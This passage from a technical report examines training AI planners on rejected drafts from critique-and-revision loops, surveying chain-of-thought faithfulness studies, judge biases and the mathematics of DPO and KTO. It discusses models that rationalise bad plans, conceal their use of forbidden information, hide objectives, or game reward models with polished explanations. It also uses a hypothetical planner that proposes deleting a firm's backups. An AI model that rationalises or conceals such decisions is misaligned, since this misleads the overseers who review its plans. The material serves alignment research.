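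They measured agreement by how much a rationale helped another model predict the student's answer, and the extra training on wrong answers improved this score. Accuracy on the four question-answering datasets stayed about the same. The student followed its rationales more closely without making better decisions, and a planner that does this will follow a bad rationale to a bad plan. The benefit comes when somebody corrects the rationale. Better rationales raised this student's accuracy more than that of students trained without the wrong answers.

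The teacher's part in SCOTT also shows the limit of *swapped notes*. To get rationales that fit the answer, the researchers favoured words that were more plausible given that answer than given another one. Human raters judged that 63% of these rationales supported the answer, against 48% with ordinary generation, although the three raters agreed with each other only fairly well. The researchers then used the same technique to write rationales for wrong answers, because it can tie an argument more closely to any conclusion, right or wrong.

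In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) added a penalty on bad reasoning. Their system, FRODO, has one small model that writes reasoning and another that uses it to answer. They trained the writing model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs, to prefer correct reasoning to irrelevant reasoning or to reasoning that leads to a different answer (counterfactual reasoning). As in SCOTT, the answering model learned to follow both correct and counterfactual reasoning to their conclusions. It also learned to score the correct answer higher after correct reasoning than after counterfactual reasoning.

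FRODO improved both decisions and agreement. With 770-million-parameter models, its accuracy on four datasets was 4.7 to 5.7 points higher than that of models trained on the reasoning without contrasts. Its answers also depended more on its reasoning. On a set of yes-or-no questions, giving it counterfactual reasoning written by GPT-4 lowered accuracy by 39.9 points, against 32.2 for the comparison model. But the penalty on bad reasoning, the part most like a penalty on rejected drafts, contributed least. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on average, while removing the training on wrong answers after wrong reasoning lowered it by 3.1. Paul and colleagues also had a language model write the bad reasoning for questions with known answers, whereas a rejected draft is usually much closer to the final plan, and there is no answer key to show which is better.

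### Removing the temptation

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo without negative examples. They asked the model questions without any hint and kept its reasoning. Then they added a user's suggestion of a randomly chosen answer to each question and trained the model to respond as if the suggestion were not there. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer.

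On new tasks, this excess fell by 86% for the kind of suggestion used in training and by 37% on average for eight other kinds of bias. Training the model on its own ordinary answers, as a control, gave reductions of 28% and 12%. Every biased answer in the test was wrong, so the measure concerns decisions rather than agreement. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed (61.5%, against 61.1% for the control and 62.9% for the original model). Chua and colleagues also reviewed 971 responses by hand and found that coherent but biased reasoning, the kind a judge is least likely to catch, fell from 27.2% of responses to 15.1%.

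Two of their results bear directly on planners. In one test, they inserted a wrong answer as if the model had already given it, then asked the model to explain its reasoning, much as a planner justifies a plan it has already made. The excess of wrong answers fell from 33 to 25 points, one of the weaker improvements, so training against a different bias helps only a little once a model has committed to an answer. In the other test, they trained on answers without reasoning, and biased reasoning on the eight other biases still fell by 30%, compared with 38% when the training included reasoning. This is the best evidence that training on plans alone could also improve the text around them, although it comes from supervised training on good answers and not from a penalty on bad ones.

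The method needs a version of the situation without the temptation. In the cloud bill example, developers could remove a line that promises the agent a better rating for larger savings, collect the agent's plans, and train it to produce the same plans with the line put back. They can't remove a temptation that is part of the job, as the savings target is.

### What goes wrong when one score covers everything

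Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested something close to *plans with notes*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B maths problems with the solution in the prompt and told it not to use the solution. In a second task, they told the model to choose a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about professions. They sampled ten responses per question, scored each complete response with a reward model, and used the best and worst as a preference pair for DPO.

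Before DPO training, having the solution in the prompt raised accuracy on the maths problems by 18.1 points, while the share of responses that admitted using it rose by only 1.6 points. DPO increased the effect of the forbidden information on answers in seven of eight comparisons, while admissions rose more slowly or fell. Picking the best-scoring of 16 responses had a similar effect without any training, raising accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% and lowering admissions from 2.7% to 1.7%. The comparison is about agreement, and the higher accuracy here partly reflects cheating.

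The reward model read only the text, so it gave the highest scores to correct answers with clean-looking explanations. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by removing the forbidden information, checking whether the answer changed, and giving the reward model the result. A critique-and-revision loop could have the same problem, because its critic also reads the plan and its explanation together. If the critic rejects a draft because the explanation is clumsy, training on the resulting pair teaches the planner to write better explanations.

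### Training models to admit things

The newest experiments come closer to training models to be candid about their reasoning. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) put cues such as a professor's supposed opinion into multiple-choice questions. A second language model, the simulator, read the first model's reasoning and predicted what it would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence. Training raised the probability of the faithful versions and penalised the unfaithful ones with a weight of 0.4.

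For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a score that combines catching influenced answers with avoiding false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the simulator caught 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. But the improvement was narrow. It was about 2 points with more general changes to the question, and on two of the four datasets it came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. In a separate test with another model, training barely helped with cues against an answer (53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for cues in favour).

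Hase and Potts measured agreement and were deliberately neutral about which evidence a model should rely on. Task accuracy fell slightly after training, usually by 1 to 2 points. In one of their cases, a user has eaten the donut her husband was saving and suggests that this was fine. After training, the model reasons that it was unacceptable, says that it will go along with her view, and gives the same answer as before. Such a note would help the manager by exposing the problem, but the plan would still be to delete the backups.

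Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, treated the explanation as following the decision, as a note follows its plan. They inserted a word into a question, for example that Jordan "secretly" stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and checked whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded explanations that mentioned the word if it had changed the answer, and explanations that left it out if it had not. The correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 in two 8-billion-parameter models. The result is again closer agreement between explanation and decision, and the researchers do not claim that the answers improved.

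Supervised training had already taught the same models to predict which words would change their answers, with a correlation above 0.66, but they were still poor at mentioning those words in their explanations. This suggests that teaching a planner to recognise a bad plan won't by itself make its notes candid, so the notes need separate training. Transfer was also poor. Training on random words helped one of the two models a little with users' opinions, and training on opinions helped neither model with random words.

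Cheah and colleagues also argue that developers can't prepare preference pairs for this purpose in advance, because what drove a decision depends on the model and changes as it trains. Rejected drafts come from a teacher, whose records can't show why the student proposed deleting the backups, but can show what is wrong with deleting them, which is true whichever model proposes it. *Candour* pairs should therefore state the plan's flaws and leave out claims about the model's motives.

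*Spilling the Beans* (2025) gives some reason to expect honesty learned in one task to carry over to others. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. It then tended to confess to hidden objectives in different tasks, even under pressure to conceal them. They deliberately made the model less accurate by training on all its turns, including the mistakes. A developer who did the same with rejected plans would teach the planner to propose them, so the loss should cover only the statement of flaws. The model also confessed under questioning, whereas the manager needs the warning without asking for it.

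Reasoning can come to match an answer more closely even when the answer is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used DPO to make reasoning more faithful and examined 15 cases in which several faithfulness scores had risen sharply. The gains often came from a closer match between reasoning and answer, but four of the 15 answers were wrong, compared with about 11% of answers overall. With so few cases, this could be chance (at the overall error rate, four or more of 15 answers would be wrong about 7% of the time), but it is a reason to report the accuracy of decisions separately from their agreement with the reasoning.

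### Which contrast to use

A developer who wants fewer bad plans should have the planner write its plan first, in a fixed format, and train only on the plan. The main argument for this is the factorisation, and Ferreira and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about the alternative of scoring the plan and text together. The experimental support is indirect. Chua and colleagues improved reasoning by training on answers alone, but none of these studies penalised rejected plans.

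If the planner reasons first, the contrast should cover the reasoning and the plan, and developers should check that the plan still follows from the reasoning. FRODO is the best precedent because it improved both accuracy and agreement, though with small models and questions with known answers. Training like SCOTT's is worth adding when people will read and correct the reasoning before the agent acts.

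Developers who want the planner's justifications to warn the judge about bad plans should use *candour*, with matching pairs for good plans and the loss applied only to the justification. Hase and Potts show that training can make models much more open about what influenced them, as do Cheah and colleagues. Neither group tested whether training can make models equally open about the flaws in their plans. *Swapped notes* is mainly useful for repairing a planner that ignores the plan when writing its notes, and developers should use it only on good plans.

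A developer who wants fewer bad plans and more honest notes should use separate training pairs for each goal. When a single pair compares complete drafts, progress on one factor can hide a lack of progress on the other. Separate pairs let the developer track π(z | s) and π(x | z, s) during training and see which has changed.

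## Collecting drafts and checking that the rejected ones are worse

A critique-and-revision loop produces rejected drafts as a by-product, but the teacher may have replaced a draft with something no better. If that happens often, training pushes the planner away from good plans. Most of the work in building the training set is therefore choosing which drafts to pair and checking the labels.

### Running the loop

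The collection has five steps:

1. The planner writes a first draft for a given situation, with a justification.
2. A teacher model criticises the draft and rewrites it. It repeats this until it has no serious objection left or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.
3. The developers save every version, together with the critique that led to the next one.
4. They form preference pairs from the saved versions.
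5. They discard pairs in which the rejected draft isn't clearly worse, and pairs in which something superficial, such as length, gives the answer away.

In Leventov's design, the teacher writes the first draft too. It seems better to have the planner write it, because the penalty then falls on a plan that the planner itself proposed. The developers should store the plan and its justification in separate fields, so that the loss can cover one without the other. The critiques are worth keeping because they supply the flaws for *candour* pairs and let a reviewer check later whether the next draft fixed the fault. The developers should also mark runs that hit the round limit, since the teacher may still have had objections to the last version.

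### Which drafts to pair

Suppose a run on the cloud bill produces five drafts:

| Draft | Plan | Monthly saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete the nightly backups | $10,000 |
| 2 | Back up once a week instead of every night | $8,500 |
| 3 | Keep the backups, switch off test servers at night, move old logs | $8,000 |
| 4 | As draft 3, but only for teams that volunteer | $3,000 |
| 5 | As draft 3, but teams can opt out | $7,000 |

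This time the teacher acted on a complaint it had earlier dropped as forced, that engineers may find the switch-off patronising. If the complaint was forced, draft 3 is the best of the five plans and the final plan is second best.

Pairing the final plan, draft 5, with every rejected draft gives four pairs, one of which wrongly marks draft 5 as better than draft 3. Pairing each draft with the next also gives four pairs, one of which wrongly marks draft 4 as better than draft 3. Pairing the final plan with only the first draft gives one pair, which is correct.

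Suppose each revision has an 80% chance of improving the draft, independently of the others. The number of wrong labels over many runs then depends on whether failed revisions leave the draft about as good as before or make it worse by as much as a successful revision improves it. A tie counts as a wrong label, since the label claims that the later draft is better.

| Pairing | Pairs from 1,000 five-draft runs | Wrong if failed revisions change nothing | Wrong if failed revisions do harm |
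|---|---|---|---|
| Final plan with every draft | 4,000 | 250 (6%) | 845 (21%) |
| Final plan with first draft | 1,000 | 2 (0.2%) | 181 (18%) |
| Each draft with the next | 4,000 | 800 (20%) | 800 (20%) |

If a failed revision leaves the draft unchanged, the label on a pair k revisions apart is wrong only if all k revisions failed, which has a probability of 0.2ᵏ. If a failed revision makes the draft worse, the later draft is better only if successes outnumber failures. In that case, pairs two revisions apart have the highest share of wrong labels, 36%, because one success and one failure cancel out.

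Pairs of neighbouring drafts are wrong 20% of the time, so longer runs contain more errors. About 59% of five-draft runs contain at least one wrong pair, and a run with 24 rejected drafts contains about five. If the final plan is instead paired with every earlier draft, all the pairs depend on the last revision. If that revision ruins the plan, all four labels in a five-draft run can be wrong.

A constant 80% is probably too kind to the later rounds, since the teacher tends to fix the worst faults first. If the four revisions succeeded 95%, 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, 29% of the neighbouring pairs would be wrong. But neighbouring drafts do have an advantage. They differ mainly in the point that the critique raised, whereas the first draft and the final plan may differ in a dozen ways, and the planner can't tell which of them mattered. (Drafts that are almost identical cause a separate problem,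 in which training makes the good plan less likely too.)

A sensible default is to pair the final plan with the first draft, and to add pairs of consecutive drafts only where a separate check confirms the revision fixed a real fault. Developers should cap the number of pairs per run. Otherwise the training set will consist mostly of situations where the teacher revised its plan the most.

### From revised answers to revision pairs

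Developers first used such loops to produce examples to imitate. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model criticised and revised each answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. They then fine-tuned a model on the revisions from all four rounds. The model therefore learned to imitate even revisions that later ones had replaced, whereas Leventov's scheme uses replaced drafts as negative examples. The researchers did not use the original answers as negative examples at this stage. In a second stage, a model compared two new answers and chose between them.

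Crowdworkers found the first-stage model less harmful than the assistant it came from, but more harmful than a model trained on human ratings of harm. The second-stage model was less harmful than all three. This is some evidence for using comparisons, though the second stage also used reinforcement learning and much more data.

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, used both the original answer and its revision, making them a preference pair and training on the pairs with DPO. They wanted a chatbot to avoid any topic that its instructions forbid, because models of the time often failed to do so. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote conversations that ended with the chatbot mentioning the forbidden topic, then criticised and rewrote the last reply, producing a dataset of 162,000 conversations.

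Castricato and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model mentioned the forbidden topic in 34% of test conversations before training and 15% afterwards, close to GPT-4's 13%. When the instructions didn't forbid the topic, the rate stayed at 34%, so the model had learned to follow the instruction rather than just to avoid certain words. They note that a team at Hugging Face used pairs of this kind at about the same time to replicate *Constitutional AI*.

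The experiment is the closest early precedent for training on rejected drafts, but it applies only partly to plans. The researchers had the bad replies written on purpose, whereas a rejected plan is an honest attempt. They could also check the labels almost mechanically, by discarding pairs in which the original didn't mention the topic or the revision still did, but no such test exists for a bad plan. They didn't train a model on the revisions alone, so it is unclear how much the rejected replies contributed.

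D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, studied what makes a pair informative. In their method, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), the model under training writes the worse output, and a stronger model revises it as little as possible to produce the better one. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4 Turbo as the reviser, using 32,000 prompts. For comparison, they used the same prompts to build datasets in which a judge chose between two finished answers, and another in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answer from scratch.

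The revision pairs gave the strongest results. The best model improved on the original by 7.65% on MixEval-Hard, a test of general ability, and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. The same strong model wrote both the revisions and the answers from scratch, so the advantage of the revisions can't be due to its strength alone. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the advantage to the small differences within pairs. The revision pairs scored 43 on their measure of word overlap, compared with 24 for the pairs with answers written from scratch. Pairs of two answers by the trainee scored 39, so small differences are not unique to revision.

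They also changed the training objective. A preference pair shows which output is better but not whether either is good. If the planner already writes better plans than the teacher's final ones, imitating those plans will make it worse. Their Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) lets the developer specify which way each probability should move. Let r(y) = β log[π(y | s) / π₀(y | s)], where π₀ is the model before training, s is the situation and β is a scaling constant. For a better output y₊ and a worse one y₋, one version of the loss is

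L = −σ(r(y₊)) + σ(r(y₋))

in which σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reducing this loss raises the probability of the better output and lowers that of the worse one. Another version, meant for models that are already better than their data, lowers both but lowers the worse one more. Some version of APO did best on all four datasets.

CLAIR depends on a reviser that is clearly stronger than the trainee. When a teacher revises its own drafts, as in Leventov's loop, there is less reason to trust that the later draft is better.

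### Why a later draft may be no better

A teacher may revise a plan to meet a forced critique, even with Leventov's check. Bai and colleagues read critiques by their 52-billion-parameter model and found them sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers, and for large models, revising without a critique worked about as well. The original answers were often so harmful that even a poorly aimed rewrite would probably have helped. Such a rewrite is more likely to make a decent plan worse. Draft 4 of the cloud plan, for example, gives up $5,000 a month to answer a weak objection.

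The teacher is also biased when it judges its own revisions. Models tend to rate their own writing above that of others (self-preference), which could lead the teacher to keep a bad first draft or treat any change it has just made as an improvement. A similar problem can arise when its earlier intentions are still in the context. Castricato and colleagues had their model outline each conversation before writing it. When they left the outline in the context during revision, the model tended to keep the forbidden topic, so they removed the outline. For plans, it makes sense to show the critic the draft without the reasoning that led to it.

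Revisions can also score higher with the critic without becoming better plans. In *Constitutional AI*, an automatic scorer rated each revision as less harmful than the one before. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the first revision had removed most of the harm and that later gains were less obvious. They warn that such scores become unreliable at the high end. Models they trained for too long against scores of this kind began adding stock phrases to their answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

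D'Oosterlinck and colleagues illustrate CLAIR with a revision that makes both real and cosmetic changes. The model had counted two Paris restaurants in a table, and GPT-4 Turbo corrected this to three. It also added that Paris has an "iconic status as a culinary capital" and that the user's example was therefore "notably pertinent". It had been told to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, and presumably added the praise for engagement. A planner trained on many such pairs would learn the salesmanship along with the corrections. An instruction to revise plans should therefore ask only for changes to what the plan does.

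Newer judges have biases that a loop could amplify. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models compare two records of an agent at work. The judges often rewarded unnecessary tool use, apparently mistaking effort for helpfulness. They also gave credit for retrying a failed step unchanged, and missed when a user changed the request halfway through. A critic with these biases would approve a revision that adds pointless checks to a plan.

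### What people prefer and what helps them

Replacing the critic with people doesn't solve the problem if they judge plans by reading them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, using an interface they built called Planorama. They had 126 people answer 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions, each with two plans written by language models. Users first picked the plan they thought would help them more, then worked through one of the two, chosen at random. The researchers recorded whether each user's first answer was right and how long it took, then combined these measures into one score with a model from educational testing that adjusts for each person's skill.

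The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored 59% for maths and 56% for trivia, and six reward models scored between 51% and 60%. Another method had a GPT-4o agent carry out both plans and chose the one that helped it more, which scored 57% for maths and 63% for trivia. Differences between users' preferences don't explain the low scores, because users did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked.

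Users preferred plans with features they could see at a glance, such as brevity and, for trivia, repetition of the question's words. In one maths question, everyone chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan with a redundant last step. In a trivia question about the director Andrew Stanton, users preferred a plan to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one to look for his "major films". The "major films" plan worked every time, but with the other plan, several users typed "biggest box office hit" into the search tool and landed on an irrelevant page.

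These results probably understate how well reading would work for judging rejected drafts. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the helpfulness scores are noisy, which pulls every agreement figure towards 50%. The researchers had also checked the plans for quality beforehand, and most failures came from people carrying out sound steps badly. Deleting the backups is a worse mistake than anything in that set, and an engineer would probably catch it. Even so, Balepur and colleagues give good reason not to accept a pair just because readers prefer the final plan or a reward model scores it higher.

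### Why the rejected drafts must look good

A rejected draft is most useful when it is a *hard negative*, meaning that it looks good but is wrong in substance. If the bad plans in the training set come with clumsy notes, the planner can satisfy the training objective just by avoiding clumsy notes. It can learn about rationalisation only from bad plans that a judge would have approved.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested convincing negative examples in mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the usual reward reversed, so that wrong answers with orderly, plausible reasoning received the highest reward. In one example, a reward model scored such a wrong solution 3.34, a correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13. They then took three models that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained each on preference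 pairs, with its own correct solutions as the preferred responses and the convincing wrong solutions as the rejected ones.

All three models got worse when the pairs contained ordinary wrong solutions, by 0.6 to 4.4 points on average over seven benchmarks. All three improved when the pairs contained convincing wrong solutions, but only by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Di and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.03%, which doesn't match their benchmark scores, and they divide the sum of seven scores by eight when averaging. The individual results are also mixed, so the evidence that ordinary wrong solutions can do harm is stronger than the evidence that convincing ones help much.

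Kirchner and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions as part of a prover-verifier game, in which a "prover" writes solutions and a "verifier" tries to tell whether they are correct. A developer could train a similar prover to write bad plans with persuasive notes. This prover would be a skilled rationaliser, so it should stay out of any system that people rely on. Its mistakes may also differ from the planner's. In Di and colleagues' data, the convincing solutions mostly had errors in facts and theorems, while the ordinary ones mostly had errors in logic.

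Choosing hard negatives from the loop's own drafts makes the label problem worse. Suppose that 80% of rejected drafts are worse than the final plan, and the other 20% are as good or better, so the teacher should have kept them. A judge approves half of the worse drafts, because their notes are persuasive, and 90% of the others. If the developers keep only the approved drafts, 31% of the labels are wrong, up from 20%.

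Wrong labels can cancel the benefit of training. In another experiment, Di and colleagues removed the requirement that the negative examples have wrong answers. The trained model then averaged 27.0 on five maths benchmarks, compared with 34.5 with the requirement and 33.3 without this training. They don't say how many of the negative examples were correct, so the result doesn't show what error rate is tolerable.

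### Building pairs with known faults

A developer can avoid this conflict by starting from a good plan and damaging it. Wang and colleagues did this for part of Plan-RewardBench, their test set of 1,171 pairs. They took high-scoring records of agents at work and had a model introduce a single fault, such as ignoring a changed requirement. The model could change only the text that the agent wrote, not the tool calls, their results or the general style. For the cloud bill, a developer could change one line of the plan about test servers and old logs, so that it moves last week's backups to the cheap storage along with the logs and deletes them after a day. The developer then knows which plan is worse without asking a judge.

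Inserted faults may differ from the ones planners make on their own, so they can't fully replace natural drafts. In Plan-RewardBench, 70% of the records came from ordinary runs by several models, 22% from edits by language models and 8% from rule-based changes, such as dropping a budget limit or repeating a failed call.

Damaging a good plan also keeps the two versions close in length and style, which takes more effort with natural drafts. Each revision tends to add a caveat or an extra step, so final plans may run longer than first drafts. Developers can have a model rewrite both versions in the same format and discard pairs that still differ by more than, say, 10% in length. They can also balance the set so that the rejected draft is longer in half of the pairs. They can then test whether length, number of steps and similar features are enough to guess which version was rejected. If the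 guesses are right much more than half the time, the set needs more work.

In most categories of Plan-RewardBench, the better and worse records have average lengths within a few per cent of each other. In the harder multi-turn planning tasks, for example, the better records average 6,523 tokens and the worse ones 6,554. The exception is the category on refusing unsafe requests, where the better records average 1,219 tokens and the worse ones 2,233, so a judge that always picked the shorter record might do quite well.

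### Filtering what remains

For natural drafts, Wang and colleagues' procedure is a good model because it ignores the order in which the versions appeared. Three judges score each record from 1 to 5, and the median is its score. If the scores are two or more points apart, or the judges disagree about a serious fault, the record gets a further review, and the researchers drop it if it remains unclear. They pair high-scoring records with lower-scoring ones, and a separate comparison must confirm each pair. For the five drafts of the cloud plan, this procedure could identify draft 3 as the best, and it would then be the better half of every pair.

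The researchers did not use the models that generated the records as judges, though GPT-5 made some of the small edits and GPT-5.1 was one of the judges. Two people also independently compared 291 of the pairs. They agreed well overall, and least well on complex planning. Their agreement shows that people can make such comparisons consistently, but not that the judges' labels are right.

How much a filter helps depends on the accuracy of the judge. The best evaluator on Plan-RewardBench, Qwen-Plus, agreed with the labels 70% of the time on average. GPT-5 managed only 46% on the harder multi-turn planning tasks, although it was the best at judging refusals. Suppose that 80% of a developer's labels are right, and that the developer keeps only the pairs on which a 70% judge agrees. The share of correct labels among them is

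(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 90%

so the filter halves the error rate and discards 38% of the pairs. With a judge that is right 59% of the time, like GPT-4o on the maths plans in Planorama, 15% of the remaining labels would still be wrong. Later models may well judge better. But the calculation also assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the teacher's. If both fall for the same well-written note, the filter will keep exactly the pairs it should remove.

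Running the plans avoids this, because the wording of the notes can't change the outcome. A developer could copy the firm's database to a test system, delete a table there, and try to recover it under each plan. Under draft 1 the table is lost, under draft 2 the firm may lose almost a week of orders, and under draft 3 it loses less than a day's. Such tests reveal only the failures that somebody thought to simulate, and they are expensive enough that most developers could afford them for a sample of pairs at best. A random sample can still show roughly how many labels in the whole set are wrong. If 40 of 200 tested pairs have wrong labels, the true rate is probably between 15% and 26%, and the developer should tighten the filter before training on the rest.

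## Choosing a training objective and how hard to push

After filtering the pairs, a developer has to choose the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The five main options differ in how directly they act on a rejected draft. In the formulas, s is the situation, y₊ is the final plan, y₋ is a rejected draft, and π₀ is the planner before this training. Each y covers only the text the developer has chosen to train on, such as the plan without its note.

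### Imitating the final plan

The simplest loss ignores the rejected drafts and needs only situations and final plans:

L = −log π(y₊ | s)

Reducing the loss on the final plan makes that plan more likely. Because probabilities sum to one, other plans become slightly less likely overall, but nothing in the loss specifically lowers the probability of the rejected draft. If the draft and the final plan share most of their wording, training can even make the draft more likely.

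Imitation also copies any faults in the final plan. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) saw this with 7-billion-parameter models. They kept the set of maths problems fixed and trained a model on more and more of its own correct solutions. The gains levelled off, and on one of the two tests they reversed. Setlur and colleagues blamed solutions that reach the right answer through wrong or irrelevant steps. When they deliberately inserted more such steps, the resulting model did worse than the one that had written the solutions.

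### Penalising the draft token by token

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty on the rejected draft:

L = −log π(y₊ | s) − α Σₜ log[1 − π(y₋,ₜ | s, y₋,<ₜ)]

Here y₋,ₜ is the draft's t-th token, y₋,<ₜ is everything before it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to each token separately because a whole plan is so improbable that one minus its probability is practically one, which would give almost no training signal. Before choosing a token, the network gives every candidate a score and converts the scores to probabilities. The penalty lowers the score of each token in the draft in proportion to that token's probability, so it weakens as the token becomes less probable. The method needs final plans and rejected drafts, but they don't have to come in pairs.

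Its weakness is that it penalises harmless words along with the bad idea. Suppose the final plan and the draft both open with "To cut the bill by a quarter, the firm should". The first term raises the probability of each of those tokens and the second lowers it, and they balance at 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, every token in the shared opening settles at 50%, and the planner would produce a ten-token opening about one time in a thousand. With α = 0.1, each token settles at 91%, but the penalty on the deletion is also ten times weaker.

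### Direct Preference Optimization

DPO avoids this by comparing the two texts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with a common aim in training, which is to earn a high reward R without drifting far from π₀. They measured drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π(y | s)/π₀(y | s)] over the outputs that the new policy writes. The policy that maximises the average reward minus β times this drift is

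π*(y | s) = π₀(y | s) · exp(R(s, y)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives R = β log[π*(y | s)/π₀(y | s)] + β log Z(s). Rafailov and colleagues then assumed that a judge prefers y₊ to y₋ with probability σ(R(s, y₊) − R(s, y₋)), a standard model of comparisons. Z(s) is the same for both plans and cancels. With r(y) = β log[π(y | s)/π₀(y | s)], as in Anchored Preference Optimization, the loss for one pair is

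L = −log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋))

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the formula itself limits drift because it includes π₀, so the developer needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The data must be pairs of plans for the same situation.

Write ∇log π(y | s) for the change to the network's weights that raises the log-probability of y fastest. Each step of training then moves the weights in the direction

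βw · [∇log π(y₊ | s) − ∇log π(y₋ | s)], with w = σ(r(y₋) − r(y₊))

Training pushes as hard against the rejected draft as it does toward the final plan, and the two pushes cancel on any opening they share. The weight w is large when the planner has moved the wrong way on this pair and shrinks as it learns the preference. Without this weight, training would push just as hard against a draft that the planner has almost stopped writing. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simple version without the weight can make a model's output degenerate.

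### One update on the cloud bill

Suppose the planner has four options for the cloud bill. It has a 20% chance of proposing to delete the backups, a 10% chance of proposing to switch off test servers and move old logs, a 30% chance of proposing weekly backups, and a 40% chance of proposing anything else. Training can adjust each option's score separately. The pair ranks the test-server plan above deleting the backups.

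Before the first step, π equals π₀, so both values of r are zero and w = 0.5. With β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10 (large, because there are only four numbers to adjust), the step size is 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. DPO adds 0.5 to the test-server plan's score and subtracts 0.5 from the deletion plan's. This multiplies the test-server plan's probability by 1.65 and the deletion plan's by 0.61, before all four probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The table compares the result with steps of the same size for other losses. In the last column, an added imitation term, −0.05 log π(y₊ | s), pushes the good plan up about as strongly as DPO does.

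| Plan | Before | Imitation only | Penalty only | DPO | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete backups | 20% | 19.6% | 12.5% | 12.3% | 11.5% |
| Switch off test servers, move logs | 10% | 17.0% | 9.8% | 16.7% | 27.1% |
| Back up weekly | 30% | 28.0% | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.1% |
| Anything else | 40% | 35.5% | 45.4% | 40.6% | 34.3% |

Imitation raises the probability of the test-server plan about as much as DPO does, but barely lowers that of the deletion plan. A penalty alone makes the deletion plan less likely, and the probability it loses moves to plans that were already likely, including the mediocre weekly backup. DPO changes the balance within the pair and leaves the weekly backup's probability where it was, because the pair doesn't include that plan. Adding imitation to DPO takes probability from every other plan, which helps only if the final plan is good.

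In a real network, the probabilities of all plans depend on the same weights, so changing one plan's probability also changes the others. DPO can therefore lower the probability of the good plan along with that of the bad one (likelihood displacement).

### What β controls

A smaller β penalizes drift less, so training pushes further before it eases off. After the first step in the example, the odds of the test-server plan against the deletion have risen by a factor of e, about 2.7. The table shows how much push remains for three of the β values that Rafailov and colleagues tried, assuming the learning rate keeps the first step the same.

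| β | Push remaining after the first step | Final odds, test servers to deletion, with 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 524,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 54% | 2 to 1 |
| 5 | 1% | 2 to 3 |

The last column is for the case where this pair, or others that the planner can't distinguish from it, appears many times and 80% of the labels are right. The loss is then lowest when σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)) = 0.8, which multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 2 by 4^(1/β). With β = 0.1, training to convergence nearly eliminates the deletion, even though one label in five is wrong. With β = 5, the deletion remains the more likely of the two plans. If all the labels are the same, no finite odds minimize the loss at any β, so the odds keep growing for as long as training continues.

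Developers usually stop training long before these limits, so the number of steps and the learning rate also matter. But the calculation shows why β should depend on how the pairs were labeled. A low β suits pairs that a test has confirmed, such as a failed attempt to restore the database, while a higher one suits pairs that rest on a critic's opinion.

### Learning without pairs

Sometimes a developer has good and bad plans but no two for the same situation, for example a log of plans that managers approved or vetoed. KTO, which Williams and colleagues used on simulated users' ratings, accepts such data. Its loss for one plan is

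L = λ₊ · [1 − σ(r(y) − βk)] if the plan is good
L = λ₋ · [1 − σ(βk − r(y))] if the plan is bad

The constants λ₊ and λ₋ weight the two kinds of example, and k estimates how far the policy has drifted from π₀ overall, using the same KL divergence as before. The objective therefore compares each plan with the policy's average drift instead of with a paired plan. A five-draft run of the loop gives one final plan and four rejected drafts, so λ₊ = 1 and λ₋ = ¼ would give the two kinds equal total weight.

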